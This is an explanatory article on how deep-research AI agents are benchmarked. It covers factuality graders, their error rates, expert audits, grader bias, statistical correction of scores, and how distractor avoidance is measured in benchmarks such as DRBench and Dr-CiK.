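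| Model | 64,000 tokens | 512,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| GLM-4.7 | 84.5% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.3% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.4% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.9% | 45.2% |

Making the collection eight times larger had little effect on factual accuracy, which improved for two of these models. It had more effect on what the agents found. Claude Sonnet 4's reports contained 55% of the needed facts with the smaller collection and 42% with the larger one. A model can support what it writes equally well whether it has found most of the evidence or very little of it.

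A report can also look complete without being well supported. GPT-4.1 met 83% of the requirements in its instructions, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 87%, but its factual accuracy was 31 points lower. In later results from *DeepResearch Bench*, LangChain's agent, running on GPT-5, scored higher for report quality than Google's and OpenAI's agents, but its citation accuracy was 33%, compared with 78% for Google's and 75% for OpenAI's. Reports without citations count as zero, so missing citations may explain part of the gap.

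Stronger models have since replaced most of those in these tables. Some newer models have scores on *DRACO* (2026), a set of 100 tasks based on requests to Perplexity's agent, but this benchmark uses another kind of rule. For each task, experts write a list of about 39 criteria, roughly half of which concern factual accuracy. Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if it describes a mistake:

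- score = the sum of the weights of all criteria met / the sum of the positive weights

Scores below zero count as zero. Suppose the experts gave 20 points for the correct traceability deadline, 10 for the number of suppliers that can't send lot codes and 10 for the cost of the scanners, and took away 10 for giving the old deadline. The grocery report would earn 20 points and lose 10, for a score of 10 out of 40, or 25%.

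Weights let an important error lower the score more than a trivial one, which a simple share of claims can't do. But the grader checks only for what the experts listed. On average, a task has about 20 criteria for facts the report should state and fewer than one for a factual mistake to avoid. The false claim about managers' training wouldn't lower the grocery report's score unless a criterion happened to cover it.

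Perplexity created *DRACO*, and its own system came first in the benchmark's February 2026 results. Perplexity Deep Research, running on Claude Opus 4.6, scored 70.5%, ahead of Gemini Deep Research with 59.0% and OpenAI Deep Research, running on o3, with 52.1%. The ranking stayed the same when other models did the grading, but the scores changed.

Results are hard to compare when different models grade them. In June 2026, Steel.dev's leaderboard listed MiniMax M3 at 73.2% and Claude Fable 5 at 65.3%. MiniMax had tested its own model, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the grader. OpenRouter had tested Claude Fable 5 on only 93 of the 100 tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the grader. Steel.dev describes OpenRouter's grader as stricter and warns against comparing the two sets of scores, so the gap of about eight points doesn't show that MiniMax M3 is more accurate.

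## How graders check claims, and how often they are wrong

A grader can reject a claim that is supported or accept one that isn't. How often it makes each mistake depends largely on what it reads before deciding. Some graders read a few passages from the cited document, some read extracts from a page of search results, and some open whole documents and ask questions about their contents.

### Checking the cited document

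*DRBench*'s grader reads only a small part of each source. It splits the cited document into chunks and uses an embedding model to turn the claim and each chunk into lists of numbers. Text with similar meanings gets similar lists, so the grader picks the five chunks whose lists are closest to the claim's.

GPT-4o then reads the claim and the five chunks and decides whether they support it. Its instructions allow differences in wording, but every important number, date and name in the claim has to appear in the chunks, and nothing in them may contradict the claim.

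This should work well for checking the scanner price in the grocery report, because one line of the budget spreadsheet probably states it. The number of suppliers that can't send lot codes could be harder to check. Suppose the supplier survey has a row for each of the 210 suppliers but no total. The five closest chunks might contain only 40 of the rows, so GPT-4o would reject the claim even though the whole survey supports it. False rejections like this are the main risk when the evidence is spread across a long document.

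A grader that reads only five chunks can also accept a false claim. If a note on another sheet of the budget said that the $1.8 million excluded installation, the grader might miss it.

Han and colleagues' grader checks some uncited claims against citations in earlier sentences, which can cause another kind of error. If it links a claim to the wrong sentence and never opens the right source, it will label a well-supported claim "Not Supported". The researchers consider the system robust to wrong links because the linked source must still support the claim, but this requirement only protects against false acceptances.

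### Searching the web and judging snippets

SAFE, a checker from 2024, searches for evidence instead of relying on the report's citations. As Huang and colleagues describe it, SAFE splits a text into atomic facts, sends a series of Google queries about each one, and judges the fact from snippets, the short extracts shown under each search result. *VERISCORE* works similarly. FIRE, a checker from 2025, uses the results of each search to either give a verdict or write another query.

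Snippets are good evidence for facts that a web page states in a single sentence. For example, a search would probably find a nearly word-for-word statement of the FDA's right to ask for records within 24 hours. But many claims in research reports summarize a whole paper or combine several, and no snippet contains them. These checkers often label a claim "unsupported" when the search finds nothing decisive, so they tend to reject claims that a careful reader of the full papers would accept.

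### Reading whole documents

DeepFact-Eval, the grader that Huang and colleagues built, is itself a small research agent. It checks a sentence in five steps:

1. It reads the whole report to work out what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries covering different parts of the subject.
3. It retrieves documents through Google, and a cheaper model summarizes each one.
4. It asks follow-up questions about each document to recover details that the summary left out.
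5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If it doesn't, it can search once more before giving a verdict with reasons.

The follow-up questions matter because a summary can match a claim's topic but omit the detail that makes the claim wrong. For example, one test sentence states that grit was the primary factor in the listening scores of 245 people learning languages on Duolingo. A summary of the study might well mention grit and listening, but finding out that motivation and age also played a part would take a more specific question.

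General research agents can also check claims, but they tend to accept a claim once they have found material on the same subject. DeepFact-Eval makes this mistake less often, though it still misses small details in long sentences. For example, it accepted a mostly correct sentence that wrongly listed Natural Questions among datasets of "multi-hop" questions, which require combining several facts. A single fact is generally enough to answer a question in Natural Questions.

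DeepFact-Eval can also rely on a second-hand description. In one case, it checked a report's claim that researchers had trained a special model to evaluate long texts. It found a paper by another team that described the researchers' work this way, and accepted the claim. An expert looked up the original work and found that the researchers had used existing language models instead.

### Testing the experts

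Measuring a grader's accuracy requires claims with known answers, which usually come from experts. To test whether experts are accurate enough, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists who had published in fields such as control theory, public health and environmental engineering. Each specialist wrote six research questions on their own subject. Three agents, one from OpenAI, one from Google and one open-source, wrote reports on these questions. The specialist then picked one report from each agent, choosing those they felt most confident checking.

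The specialists then judged about 40 claims per report. They counted a sentence as supported if sources backed every part of it and no equally credible source contradicted it. This is closer to testing whether the sentence is true than to checking one citation.

The claims included 143 hidden tests. For 23 of these, the researchers chose narrow claims with clear citations and confirmed that the sources supported them. They made the other 120 by planting errors in real sentences from the reports. For example, they swapped the findings of two studies in one sentence, and in another they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, but they didn't know which claims were tests.

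Working alone, the specialists correctly judged 87 of the 143 hidden claims (60.8%). Rejecting every claim would have been correct 84% of the time, because 120 of the claims were wrong.

The score therefore depends mostly on how many planted errors the specialists noticed. They made 56 mistakes, of which at most 23 could have been rejections of supported claims, since there were only 23 such claims. So they accepted between 33 and 56 of the planted errors, or 28% to 47%.

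The same specialists might score much higher on a more ordinary mix of claims. Someone who accepted every supported claim and caught 53% of the errors would score 61% on the hidden tests, but 87% on a set in which 73% of the claims were supported. The study is good evidence that specialists overlook many subtle errors, but it doesn't show that they misjudge 39% of the claims in a typical report.

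The hidden tests seem to have been fair. About a month after the main work, the researchers showed the specialists how they had made the test claims, and the specialists agreed with 99.3% of the intended answers.

### Auditing an agent's verdicts

Huang and colleagues then tried using the specialists' time differently, in a method they call Audit-then-Score. An agent checks every claim and gives a verdict with its reasons. When the agent disagrees with the current answer, a specialist compares the evidence for both and keeps the answer with the stronger case. After this review, the researchers score the agent against the revised answers.

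The specialists did this three times, auditing increasingly capable agents: SmolAgents, a general-purpose agent, on GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval on GPT-4.1, and finally DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5. The specialists' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to about 80%, then about 86%, and finally 90.9%.

The table shows what happened to the 143 hidden claims in the first round of auditing, with the published percentages converted to counts.

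| Specialist's first answer | Agent's answer | Claims | Specialist right after auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The specialists did not just copy the agent. They kept their answer in 19 of the 23 cases where they had been right and the agent was wrong, and changed it in 32 of the 40 cases where they had been wrong and the agent was right.

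The specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong. The method sends a claim to a specialist only when there is a disagreement, so a shared mistake stays in the benchmark until a better agent disputes it. The study also had no comparison group that rechecked the disputed claims without an agent's help, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a second look.

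Auditing took less expert time than the original checking. The whole benchmark took more than 400 hours of expert work. On the main test set, the three rounds of auditing took about a third of the experts' time, most of it in the first round.

The main test set contains 621 claims from 15 reports. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims are unsupported according to the final answers. The researchers took most of the sample from claims central to a report's argument and favoured those that SmolAgents had flagged as doubtful, so the 27% figure can't be generalized to all claims in deep-research reports.

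This kind of sampling can considerably raise the share of flagged claims. If SmolAgents flagged 20% of a report's claims, and each was three times as likely to be sampled as an unflagged claim, flagged claims would make up about 43% of the sample. The rate for whole reports is probably lower than 27%, but the study doesn't measure it.

### Comparing the graders

Huang and colleagues ran several graders, all using GPT-4.1, on the 621 claims. FactCheck-GPT is another checker that relies on snippets, and GPT Researcher is an open-source research agent.

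| Grader | Type | Accuracy | Share of supported claims it accepted | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *VERISCORE* | Snippets | 52.5% | 37% | Negligible |
| FactCheck-GPT | Snippets | 55.0% | 51% | Negligible |
| SAFE | Snippets | 55.9% | 41% | Negligible |
| FIRE | Snippets | 58.5% | 58% | Negligible |
| GPT Researcher | General research agent | 69.1% | 99% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | Purpose-built agent | 76.3% | 89% | $0.21 |
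| DeepFact-Eval | Purpose-built agent | 83.4% | 88% | $1.16 |

About 59% of the claims in the test set are supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would beat all four snippet checkers. *VERISCORE* and SAFE rejected more than half of the supported claims.

The test puts these checkers at a disadvantage, though, because they judge atomic facts, while the researchers scored whole sentences, and a sentence fails if any fact in it fails. A checker that accepted each supported fact 80% of the time would accept a sentence containing three of them only about 51% of the time. The results show that snippet checkers do badly on sentences from research reports, but the checkers may still work well on simple biographies.

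GPT Researcher made the opposite mistake. It accepted almost every supported claim, but its published precision and recall imply that it also accepted more than 70% of the unsupported ones. Deeper searching raised the cost to $0.28 per claim without improving its accuracy.

DeepFact-Eval was much better balanced. It accepted 88% of the supported claims and, by the same calculation, rejected roughly three-quarters of the unsupported ones. Across thousands of random resamples of the 15 reports, its lead over GPT Researcher was between 7 and 23 percentage points 95% of the time, so a few unusual reports probably don't explain it.

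The comparison does favour DeepFact-Eval in another way. The specialists audited verdicts from three agents, two of which were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its arguments helped determine the answers used to score it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can adapt a benchmark to how the agents involved reason and search. They plan to have experts audit the answers again once updates have changed more than 5% of them.

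The researchers also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets that it had not been used to build. On 188 scientific claims from one of these, SciFact, it agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. Experts re-examined the disagreements and found some of the existing labels doubtful. For example, "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" was labeled true in SciFact, but the study behind the claim had found only that common variants of this gene had no convincing association with the disease. A rare variant may well increase the risk.

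After this review, DeepFact-Eval's estimated accuracy on SciFact was 94.7%. That may be too high, because the review covered only disagreements between the grader and the dataset. Such a review can raise the grader's score but can't lower it, since it misses cases where both made the same mistake.

Cost is the main obstacle to using DeepFact-Eval widely. At $1.16 per claim, checking a report with 100 claims would cost $116. Grouping related claims makes it much cheaper but lowers its accuracy by about seven percentage points. Running DeepFact-Eval on GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 raised its accuracy to 87.2%.

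### Agreement with people

Many benchmarks report how often the grader and human judges reach the same verdict. This figure, called raw agreement, can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose a person finds that 90 of 100 claims are supported. A grader that always answers "supported" would agree with the person 90% of the time without checking anything.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this by estimating how much agreement would occur by chance:

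- kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the grader and the person would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. In the example it is 90%, the same as the raw agreement, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1.

*DRBench* had four people check 264 insights from agents' reports. The grader agreed with them on 91.3% of the insights, with a kappa of 0.683. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 73%, which would arise if the grader and the people each gave the rarer verdict for about 16% of the insights, or roughly 43. In that case, they would have agreed on that verdict for only about 32 insights, so the 91.3% comes largely from agreement on the more common verdict.

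More importantly, this check was about insight recall. People judged whether each insight matched a needed fact, not whether the cited document supported it. In further tests of the matching, described in the benchmark's appendices, rewording insights from 10 reports hardly changed the recall scores. When five people compared insights from different models, their preferences broadly followed those scores. None of these tests measured how accurately GPT-4o judges support, so the 91.3% shouldn't be taken as the accuracy of the benchmark's factuality score.

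In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a person compare 80 pairs of research reports and choose the better one or call it a tie. Their automatic evaluator made the same choice for 69 pairs, or 86%, with a kappa of 0.746. The raw agreement is lower than *DRBench*'s, but the kappa is higher because the agreement expected by chance is also lower, at about 46%.

The evaluator agreed with the person on only 59% of the pairs about which report had better evidence, less than for reasoning, readability or any other quality. Its overall agreement stayed at 69 out of 80 when it was given the results of checks on outside sources. This suggests that overall preferences are a poor way to test a fact-checker, since a reader may prefer the clearer or deeper report without checking its sources. However, only one person judged the pairs, so some of the disagreements may reflect that person's taste.

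Wang and colleagues tested fact-checking more directly. Four experts labelled 80 statements, and the web-searching grader agreed with 73% of their labels. An expert then rechecked 20 of the disputed statements and sided with the grader on 14, so the grader may be more accurate than 73% suggests. But the expert had help from GPT-5.2, which might share some mistakes with the grader's model, GPT-5-mini, since OpenAI made both. The recheck also left out statements on which the grader and the experts agreed, so it would have missed any errors they had in common.

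### Do graders favour their own family?

A grader might give higher scores to agents that run on models from the same company, perhaps because their style is familiar to it or because it makes the same mistakes they do. Researchers can look for this bias, called self-preference, by replacing the grader and seeing which agents' scores rise or fall.

*DRBench*'s researchers regraded reports on 15 tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in place of GPT-4o. The factuality scores barely moved.

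| Model running the agent | Graded by GPT-4o | Graded by Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat 3.1 | 70.3% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 60.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 58.4% | 58.1% |

If both graders favoured their own family, the Llama agent's score should rise relative to the two OpenAI agents' scores when Llama does the grading. It rose by only 0.2 percentage points relative to the GPT-4o agent's score and fell relative to the GPT-5 agent's. Self-preference therefore seems negligible here. The test doesn't show that either grader was accurate, because both may have made the same mistakes, and similar averages can hide disagreements about individual claims.

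Scores for a report's overall quality leave more room for bias than yes-or-no verdicts on claims. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate the quality of reports from nine agents, and Google's own agent came first with 8.51 out of 10. When GPT-5 rated the reports, Google's agent still came first, and seven of the nine agents kept their places. Its lead over second place shrank from 0.98 points to 0.56, but GPT-5's ratings were also closer together overall. The researchers didn't repeat their fact-checking with a different model.

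Wu and colleagues had three models grade the same four agents. GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model ranked them in the same order. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved Meituan's LongCat agent above OpenAI's and Anthropic's into first place, but left Google's agent where it was, so self-preference doesn't explain the change. In the benchmark's main results, which GPT-5.5 graded, OpenAI's agent beat LongCat by less than half a point out of 100, a lead small enough that even a slight grader bias could account for it.

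Graders that compare two reports can also be influenced by which one comes first. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order, GPT-5.5 chose the other report in 6% of comparisons and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 15%. They therefore ran each comparison in both orders and combined the results. Graders that judge one claim at a time don't have this problem.

### Correcting a score for the grader's errors

If we know how often a grader makes each kind of mistake, we can work out how its errors change a factuality score. Sensitivity is the share of supported claims that the grader accepts. Specificity is the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If p is the true share of supported claims in a set of reports, then:

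- observed score = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first part of the formula counts supported claims that the grader correctly accepts, and the second part counts unsupported claims that it wrongly accepts.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, close to the estimates for DeepFact-Eval. If 95% of an agent's claims are supported, its observed score will be 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.25, or 86.75%. An agent with 80% of its claims supported will score 77%. The true gap between the agents is 15 percentage points, but the observed gap is less than 10.

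The table compares this grader with a very strict one and a very lenient one, whose error rates are roughly those of SAFE and GPT Researcher on the 621 test claims.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score if 95% of claims are supported | Score if 80% are supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.90 | 0.75 | 87% | 77% |
| Strict | 0.40 | 0.80 | 39% | 36% |
| Lenient | 0.99 | 0.25 | 98% | 94% |

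The same agent could score 39% or 98% depending on the grader. The strict and lenient graders would also make a good agent and a mediocre one look almost equally reliable.

Grader error can raise or lower a score. The balanced grader would give a score of 57.5% to an agent with 50% of its claims supported. It overstates the share of supported claims when the true share is below about 71% and understates it when the true share is higher.

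Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

- p = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For an observed score of 77%, the corrected score is (0.77 + 0.75 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.75 − 1) = 0.52 / 0.65 = 80%. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the grader accepts supported and unsupported claims equally often, so the denominator is zero and no correction is possible.

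The correction is accurate only if the error rates used in it are accurate. If we thought the balanced grader's sensitivity was 0.85 when it was really 0.90, we would correct a score of 86.75% to 103%, which is impossible.

Specificity is especially hard to measure for a good agent. If 95% of its claims are supported, a random sample of 100 will contain only about five unsupported ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Planting errors, as in the hidden tests, provides more unsupported claims, but a grader may catch planted errors more or less often than agents' own errors. The human answers can also be wrong, and the specialists' results show that people miss many errors when they check claims alone.

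Correcting a score also magnifies random error, so it can't make a bad grader as reliable as a good one. For the balanced grader, dividing by 0.65 turns an error of two percentage points in the observed score into about three. The same error becomes ten points for the strict grader, whose scores are divided by 0.20.

A bigger problem is that a grader's error rates may differ between agents. Suppose 85% of one agent's claims are supported, but its long sentences are hard to check, so the grader's sensitivity for this agent is only 0.80. Another agent writes simply, and 80% of its claims are supported. If the other error rates are those of the balanced grader, the first agent will score 72% and the second 77%, which reverses their true order. Applying the same correction to both scores would not fix this. It would take separate human checks for each agent, as it would for a grader that favours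 its own model family.

Finally, the correction applies to an average over many claims and can't identify which verdicts were wrong. If the balanced grader gave the grocery report 60%, the formula would correct this to about 54%. The chain still wouldn't know whether the grader had misjudged the claim about the compliance deadline.

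## Distractors: what they are and how avoiding them is scored

The grocery report cites two distractors. The holiday-shift policy is merely irrelevant to food traceability, but the outdated memo gives the chain the wrong deadline.

Agents appear to avoid planted distractors much better in some benchmarks than in others. In *DRBench*, agents leave out more than 90% of the distractor facts. In another benchmark, more than half of the documents agents cite are distractors. Much of the difference comes from the kind of distractor the researchers planted and what they counted.

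### Kinds of distractor

The distractors in *DRBench* are plausible facts about a company that don't help answer the question. A language model writes them along with the needed facts, and people review both. The model then surrounds each fact with realistic but irrelevant text to make a complete file. The task about the FSMA 204 rule has 3 needed facts and 7 distractor documents. One hard task has 16 needed facts and 33 distractor documents.

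Reviewers also spot-check the files for contradictions, so a distractor shouldn't conflict with a needed fact. An agent that repeats a distractor therefore makes its report less relevant but not false.

Xie and colleagues use real web pages. For each task, a language model reads the user's files and suggests ten search terms. It then separates the terms that should lead to the answer from related terms that should lead elsewhere. The researchers collect up to 100 search results for each term and sort the pages into three groups:

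- Supportive pages contain the evidence for the answer.
- Distractor pages come from the same searches as the supportive pages but are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate.
- Noise pages come from the searches that lead elsewhere.

For the grocery chain, distractor pages would include a news article written before the deadline moved and a scanner maker's page that praised its products without mentioning their cost. A page about tracking lost parcels would be noise. Distractor pages are more dangerous than noise because they seem to answer the question.

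*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses distractors written to push the agent towards a wrong answer. The benchmark has 279 forecasting tasks. In each, the agent receives past values of some quantity, such as weekly jobless claims, and searches a pool of documents for information that would help predict the next values. A separate forecasting model then makes a prediction from the agent's evidence. Each task has 25 distractors, five of each kind in the table. The grocery examples are invented.

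| Kind | Example from a task on jobless claims | Equivalent for the grocery chain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong variable | An account of why more workers are joining retraining programmes | The budget for scanners at shop tills instead of in warehouses |
| Wrong entity | Jobless claims in a different registry | A rival chain's budget for warehouse scanners |
| Wrong period | Interest-rate rises in 2015 and 2016, when the data start in 2022 | The outdated memo |
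| Contradicts the record | A statement that the peaks in jobless claims have been shrinking, when they have stayed roughly level | A slide stating that no warehouse uses paper any more, which the delivery records disprove |
| Irrelevant | A manual on how to submit employment data | The holiday-shift policy |

Research on irrelevant material is older than deep-research agents. In 2023, for example, Yoran and colleagues worked on making retrieval-augmented generation robust to irrelevant passages. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier benchmarks only separated relevant web pages from irrelevant ones and so overlooked pages that seem useful but mislead.

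### What makes a distractor fair

Penalizing an agent for using a distractor is reasonable only if a careful reader could have rejected the distractor from the available evidence. The grocery memo meets this condition because the agent can search the web and find that the deadline has moved to 2028. If the agent could search only the company's files, and none of them mentioned the change, even a careful reader would probably believe the memo.

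Tang and colleagues explicitly require that an agent be able to rule out every distractor by comparing it with the task description or the past data. For example, the document about shrinking peaks also predicts that jobless claims will vary less in future. The agent can't know whether that will happen, but it can see from the data that the peaks haven't shrunk.

The researchers checked all 6,975 distractors for a cue of this kind. Automatic rules, which looked for things like wrong names and dates outside the task's period, cleared 6,583. A stricter second check cleared another 386, and people inspected and cleared the last six.

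The audit shows that each document can be rejected for a reason, but not that the reason is easy to notice. For example, one distractor describes jobless claims as climbing slowly and then collapsing. To reject it, a reader would have to study the shape of individual rises and falls in the data. The evidence of fairness would be stronger if people who hadn't seen the labels could tell the distractors from the supporting documents.

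Xie and colleagues put every supportive page into every version of a task's collection, so distractors never replace the evidence. They also discarded 105 of their 280 candidate tasks because the question had several plausible interpretations or the pages didn't lead to a single answer. Otherwise, an agent might lose points for using a page that was reasonable under another reading of the question.

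Whether *DRBench* scores distractor avoidance fairly depends on whether its distractors are really irrelevant, which is a matter of judgement. For example, a price quote for resurfacing the grocery chain's car park could matter if the work would block deliveries of the new scanners. Five experts reviewed the questions in 15 of the tasks and cast 72 of their 75 votes in favour. The three objections were about how specific the question was or how difficult the distractors were.

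### Three ways to measure avoidance

*DRBench* counts facts. Its grader compares the items on the agent's list with each planted distractor fact, and the score is the share of those facts that the agent left out:

- distractor avoidance = 1 − (distractor facts reported / distractor facts planted)

The fraction in brackets is called distractor recall. The grocery report repeats one of the eight distractor facts, the memo's deadline, so its distractor recall is 12.5% and its distractor avoidance is 87.5%. Claim 7 cites the holiday-shift policy but doesn't repeat the policy's distractor fact, so this citation doesn't lower the report's distractor avoidance.

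Tang and colleagues count cited documents instead:

- distractor avoidance = cited documents that are not distractors / all cited documents

Each task's score counts only citations that lead to a real document, and the overall score is the average across all tasks with at least one such citation. The grocery report cites eight sources, but one is a dead link. Of the seven that open, the memo and the holiday-shift policy are distractors, so the report scores five out of seven, or 71%.

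This rule penalizes a report for citing a distractor even if the report rejects it. Suppose the agent had written that an internal memo gives January 2026 as the deadline but that Congress has since moved it to 2028. This would be more useful to the chain than ignoring the memo, because someone at the company may still believe the old date, but citing the memo would lower the score.

Tang and colleagues defend the rule because a distractor can affect the forecasting model that reads the evidence even when the agent has identified it as conflicting or irrelevant. They also found that such cases were rare. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cited 4,002 distractor documents across all the tasks and identified only 11 of them this way. The rule seems less suitable for reports that people read, where explaining why a source is wrong is often part of good research.

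Xie and colleagues don't score avoidance in individual reports. They run agents with and without the distractor pages and compare the results:

- effect of distractors = performance without them − performance with them

The grocery report has no score of this kind because that would require a second run with the eight distractor documents removed. If the agent then found three of the four needed facts instead of two, the distractors would have lowered recall by 25 percentage points. This comparison can reveal harm that the other two measures miss. For example, an agent might reject every distractor but spend so much time reading them that it never opens the file about the software contract.

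Agents can score well on either formula without judging documents carefully. In *DRBench*, an empty report has perfect distractor avoidance. Tang and colleagues give no score to a report without citations, but a report that cited only the supplier survey would score 100%. An agent could also raise its score by citing more good documents alongside the bad ones. If the grocery report cited ten more relevant pages, its score would rise from 71% to 88%, although it would still rely on the memo.

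### Insight recall and the high scores in DRBench

A high avoidance score means little unless the agent also found the facts it needed. *DRBench* therefore also reports insight recall, the share of needed facts that appear in the report. The grocery report includes two of the four needed facts, so its insight recall is 50%.

In the benchmark's main results, distractor avoidance ranges only from 92% to 97%, while insight recall ranges from 13% to 42%. The table also shows distractor recall, which can be compared directly with insight recall. An agent that picked planted facts at random would score about the same on both.

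| Agent | Access to files | Insight recall | Distractor recall | Distractor avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own agent on GPT-4o | Through apps | 13.2% | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| The same, with a detailed plan | Through apps | 13.3% | 2.9% | 97.1% |
| Benchmark's own agent on GPT-5 | Through apps | 36.5% | 6.8% | 93.2% |
| Benchmark's own agent on GPT-5 | Direct | 38.9% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| Perplexity | Direct | 34.2% | 3.9% | 96.1% |
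| Gemini | Direct | 40.9% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Direct | 42.0% | 3.1% | 96.9% |

The GPT-4o agent and OpenAI Deep Research had almost the same avoidance score, but OpenAI Deep Research was much better at choosing needed facts over distractors. It was about 13 times as likely to report a needed fact as a distractor fact, while the GPT-4o agent was only about three times as likely.

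*DRBench* interprets the high avoidance scores as a sign that its agent is robust against misleading or irrelevant information, but an agent that ignores the company's files will also avoid the distractors in them. The GPT-4o agent reported few planted facts of any kind, and it often relied on the web or its own prior knowledge instead of the files. With a detailed plan, it scored slightly higher on avoidance than OpenAI Deep Research, although it found less than a third as many needed facts.

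The large denominator also keeps the avoidance score high. The tasks whose counts *DRBench* lists alongside the FSMA 204 task have about two distractors for each needed fact. Given 100 needed facts and 200 distractors, an agent with the GPT-4o agent's rates would report about 13 needed facts and 8.5 distractors, so distractors would make up 39% of the planted facts in its reports. At OpenAI Deep Research's rates, the share would be 13%. These shares are rough estimates, but they differ far more than the two agents' avoidance scores, which are 95.8% and 96.9%.

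The distractors may also be easy to recognize. For one task, the researchers used an embedding model to plot the question, 16 needed facts and 33 distractor facts by similarity of meaning. The needed facts lay closer to the question than the distractors did. An agent that searches by meaning would therefore tend to retrieve the needed facts first, even if it could not judge the documents it read.

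The low recall scores have several causes, including the difficulty of finding the right file. When the DeepSeek-V3.1 agent received the files directly instead of searching through apps, its insight recall rose from 22.6% to 31.0%, while the GPT-5 agent gained only about two points. Some of the needed facts are also on the public web, and none of the agents the researchers examined found them. Letting the GPT-4o agent revise its plan as it worked raised its recall slightly, from 13.2% to 16.0%.

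Distractor avoidance has little influence on the benchmark's overall score, which is the harmonic mean of four percentages:

- overall score = 4 / (1/recall + 1/factuality + 1/avoidance + 1/quality)

A harmonic mean depends mostly on its smallest value, which here is always insight recall. If the GPT-4o agent's distractor avoidance fell from 95.8% to 70%, so that it reported seven times as many distractor facts, its overall score would fall only from 34.8 to 33.7. Raising its insight recall by 0.7 percentage points would make up the loss, so a developer trying to improve the overall score would have almost no reason to work on distractors.

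### The limit on what the grader reads

The grader in *DRBench* reads only as many items as there are needed facts, plus five, so that agents can't raise their insight recall by copying whole files. The extra five allow for reasonable findings that the benchmark's creators didn't plant. The researchers acknowledge that the cutoff may seem arbitrary and that it limits how well they can measure an agent's other useful discoveries.

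*DRBench* computes distractor recall "analogously" to insight recall, which suggests that the same limit applies to both. If so, avoidance scores can't fall very low on large tasks. In the task with 16 needed facts and 33 distractor documents, the grader would read 21 items. If each item stated one planted fact, a report containing only distractors would include at most 21 of the 33, so its avoidance score would be at least 36%. An agent that listed all 16 needed facts would have room for only five distractor facts and couldn't score below about 85%.

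The order of the list would also affect the score. The grader would read only the first nine items from the grocery report. The memo's deadline is the sixth claim, so it counts. If the agent moved it to tenth place, the report's distractor avoidance would rise from 87.5% to 100%.

A distractor might also go unscored if it appears only in the report's full text, where a user could still read it. The instructions in ServiceNow's *DrBench Enterprise Research Benchmark* call for agents to return both the full text and a list of claims, but the grader scored only the list in the published experiments.

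If the grader matches both needed facts and distractors strictly, an agent that leaves out details would score lower on insight recall and higher on distractor avoidance. The agent that left out the date "as of Q2 2024" got no credit for reporting a needed fact. Under equally strict matching, an agent that repeated a distractor fact without its date would get credit for avoiding it.

### Distractors that are harder to reject

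Of the pool's 10,342 documents, 3,367 support one of the tasks and 6,975 are distractors. Tang and colleagues tested five agents. Codex ran on GPT-5.5 and the other four on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model, so Codex's lead may come partly from its model. The agents did much worse on the forecasting tasks. Evidence recall in the table is similar to insight recall, but an agent gets full credit for a fact only if it also cites all the documents that the fact depends on.

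| Agent | Evidence recall | Share of cited documents that are distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 27.9% | 57.7% |
| LangChain's Open Deep Research | 4.3% | 76.1% |
| A simple agent that searches once | 3.9% | 79.0% |
| DRBench's own agent | 3.4% | 71.2% |
| Bench to the Future's agent | 3.3% | 77.3% |

For four of the five agents, more than 70% of the cited documents were distractors. Distractors make up 67% of the whole pool, so these agents might have done no better than choosing documents at random.

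That comparison is probably unfair to the agents. The pool serves all 279 tasks, but a typical task has only about 12 supporting documents, and documents that support other tasks don't help with it. Tang and colleagues at one point define distractors as all documents that don't support the task at hand. By that definition, distractors make up 99.9% of the pool for a typical task, so the agents did much better than chance. Even the weaker agents found 7% to 10% of the supporting documents, which would be very unlikely if they had cited a few dozen of the 10,342 documents at random.

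The avoidance score also varies between experiments. The agent that searches once scored 72.7% in a smaller test on 15 tasks, compared with 21.0% in the main results. The score may therefore depend heavily on which tasks the researchers choose or how they treat documents written for other tasks.

The different formulas explain only part of the gap between the two benchmarks' scores. DRBench's agent scores above 90% for avoidance on its own benchmark and 28.8% here. Codex cited about 14 distractor documents per task. If all of them had come from the task's own 25, Codex would have used 57% of the planted distractors and scored only 43% under *DRBench*'s formula. Some came from other tasks, so its score under that formula would be higher, but probably still far below 90%.

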